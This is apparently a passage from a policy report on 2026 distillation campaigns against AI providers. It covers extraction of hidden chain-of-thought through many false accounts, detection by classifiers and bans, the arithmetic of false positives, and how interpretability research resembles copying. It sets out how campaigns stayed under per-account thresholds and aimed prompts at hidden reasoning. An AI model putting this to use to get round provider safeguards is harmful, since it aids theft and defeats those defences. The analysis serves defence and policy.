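| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, programming, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |

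The counts come from Anthropic, and SCSP points out that nobody has verified them independently. If each reply had 1,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges in the February disclosure would contain 16 billion tokens. Their token identifiers would take up 48 GB, which would take about six minutes to transfer over a 1-gigabit line. One layer of the hypothetical model's hidden states for the same tokens would take up 524 TB and take seven weeks to transfer over the same line.

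Individual accounts in the campaigns don't look unusual either. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account. The Alibaba campaign used almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks, or roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic identified the campaigns by patterns across accounts. Together, the accounts sent tens of thousands of similar prompts about the same few abilities, and DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and timing.

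The US government took up the accusations in a White House memorandum of 23 April, which described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory accusing Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but accept that the technique itself is legitimate.

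Some campaigns target the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, also from September, describes an attempt to obtain reasoning that OpenAI does not show users. The campaign began in the first week of July, and the operators did not get into any database or stored conversations. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that there were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a core group of these users to people working for Moonshot, but it published no technical evidence for this and told Johnson that it would not share more for security reasons.

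Developers have since measured how much the reasoning helps a copier. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports an Anthropic test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of them, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) reports that in a similar OpenAI comparison on tests of cybersecurity skills, students trained on the full reasoning also generally scored higher.

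The advantage may not last through further training. OpenAI tested its students after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Javaheri and colleagues' much smaller students closed most of the same gap in mathematics when trained further. The students that saw only summaries still did well on SWE-bench, so a copier can get much of a model's programming ability without its full reasoning or hidden states.

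### How developers responded

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more exact claim, which covers only the reasoning tokens that distillers extract. The figure excludes the ordinary answers they still collect and any extraction that Anthropic failed to notice. Copiers who give up on Claude can also turn to another company's model.

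The safeguards restrict access to the reasoning, block requests that try to extract it and penalise accounts that keep trying. 许 reports that Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt. Anthropic also refused paid requests from distillers amounting to trillions of tokens, giving up what it called meaningful revenue. 新智元 reports that OpenAI was banning thousands, and sometimes tens of thousands, of coordinated accounts a week.

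The classifiers that block requests have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, so they wrongly flag fewer than one honest request in 1,000. Most flags could still be wrong if extraction is rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an extraction attempt, and a classifier catches 90% of the attempts. Out of ten million requests, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 attempts and up to 10,000 honest requests.

An account's history is better evidence than a single flag. An honest customer who sends 1,000 requests would trigger at most about one flag, while an account that does nothing but extraction would trigger 900. This assumes that false flags fall on honest customers at random. A safety researcher who asks a model about its own reasoning all day would probably trigger many more, and could end up with a history that looks like a copier's.

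The new measures already burden honest customers. 许 reports that some developers had to update their software, and that since late September Anthropic has charged for most blocked requests, including those it blocks by mistake. The NSA, CISA and FBI also want developers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, share what they find with other companies and cloud providers, and subtly alter replies to suspected distillers. If a provider wrongly suspects a researcher, altered replies could spoil the results without the researcher knowing.

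### How much distillation contributed

*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its models. When the first accusations appeared in February, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American developers routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is mainly about permission and the false accounts.

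NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is central to the companies' work. However, the amount of data a company collected does not show how much its models improved.

SCSP compares the two countries' best models on an index that Epoch AI, a research group, compiles from more than 50 benchmarks. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up came before or just as the campaigns in the advisory began, and the lead grew again while several of them were running. Distillation may still have been important, because there may have been earlier campaigns that nobody detected, and the lead might have grown faster without the later ones. SCSP warns that the index can't separate the effects of distillation from those of China's own engineering advances.

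Parts of the advisory are also hard to reconcile. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, while OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until that August and Anthropic did not release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until September. DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions, after the period the agencies give. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

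The copiers' behaviour is better evidence that they found the data useful. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Companies are unlikely to pay for millions of replies, and switch to a new release so quickly, if the replies do not improve their own models. It is unclear how much worse those models would have been without the data.

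### When research looks like copying

Researchers can need as much data as someone copying a model. Martin-Linares and Ling used 500 million tokens to train their sparse autoencoders on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. For the hypothetical model, one layer's hidden states for that many tokens would total 16 TB, which would take a day and a half to download at 1 gigabit a second. Under the 10 GB daily limit, it would take four and a half years.

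The copying experiments used a similar number of tokens to the autoencoder. The shortest hint phase for Guigon and colleagues' larger student took about 2.4 billion tokens, and some of the converted models needed fewer than 500 million in total. A provider could not tell these projects from the autoencoder by token count alone.

However, the provider would know who was asking, because it can check each member of a small research team, such as Apollo Research's in OpenAI's pilot. The campaigns depended on thousands of accounts under false names. Identity checks also burden researchers without an established institution behind them. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts most often used these routes.

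Vetting researchers is not enough unless their storage is also secure. Anyone who broke into a trustworthy researcher's computers could steal the 16 TB already collected without having to get past the provider's limits.

Anthropic looks for large numbers of similar prompts, while B4B, the defence for embedding services described earlier, detects unusually varied inputs. Honest researchers may send either, so the choice of prompts is only a limited sign of copying.

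A more useful distinction may be whether the model reads or writes the text. A researcher can train a general autoencoder on hidden states recorded while the model reads a fixed collection of public documents. The model then produces no answers or reasoning for a copier to use. The hidden states could still help a student model, but probably less than those from the model's own solutions to hard problems. Unrelated outputs taught students little about a teacher's skills unless the two models were closely related. Research on deception can't use this method because it has to examine the model while the model reasons and acts.

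A provider can also set a combined limit on layers and tokens. A researcher tracing how a model answers one question may need every layer, but only for a few prompts. All 100 layers for a million tokens take up 3.3 TB, the same as one layer for 100 million tokens. Someone training each block of a student model separately would need the hidden states on both sides of every block for a very large number of tokens, which few research projects need. But even a single layer can help someone copy the model, as the DistillLens experiments showed.

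Processing data at the provider is the most effective way to reduce the amount that leaves. The table shows what data a researcher would have to export from work on one layer of the hypothetical model.

| Research task | Hidden states taken home | Result only |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, 500 million tokens | 16 TB | 4.3 GB |
| Statistics for a simple linear probe, 10 million tokens | 328 GB | 0.27 GB |

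The autoencoder's encoder and decoder each have 65,536 × 16,384 weights, about 2.1 billion combined, so the trained autoencoder is nearly 4,000 times smaller than its training data.

A small download can still be harmful. A student model with 2.1 billion parameters would also take 4.3 GB, and training it on 500 million tokens would take about as much computing power as training the autoencoder. A provider that lets researchers run their own code therefore has to check the contents of their downloads as well as the size. The check is simple for an autoencoder, because it rebuilds hidden states from a list of features and has no layers that could write text. It is harder for newer tools such as natural language autoencoders, which include a language model trained on the teacher's hidden states.
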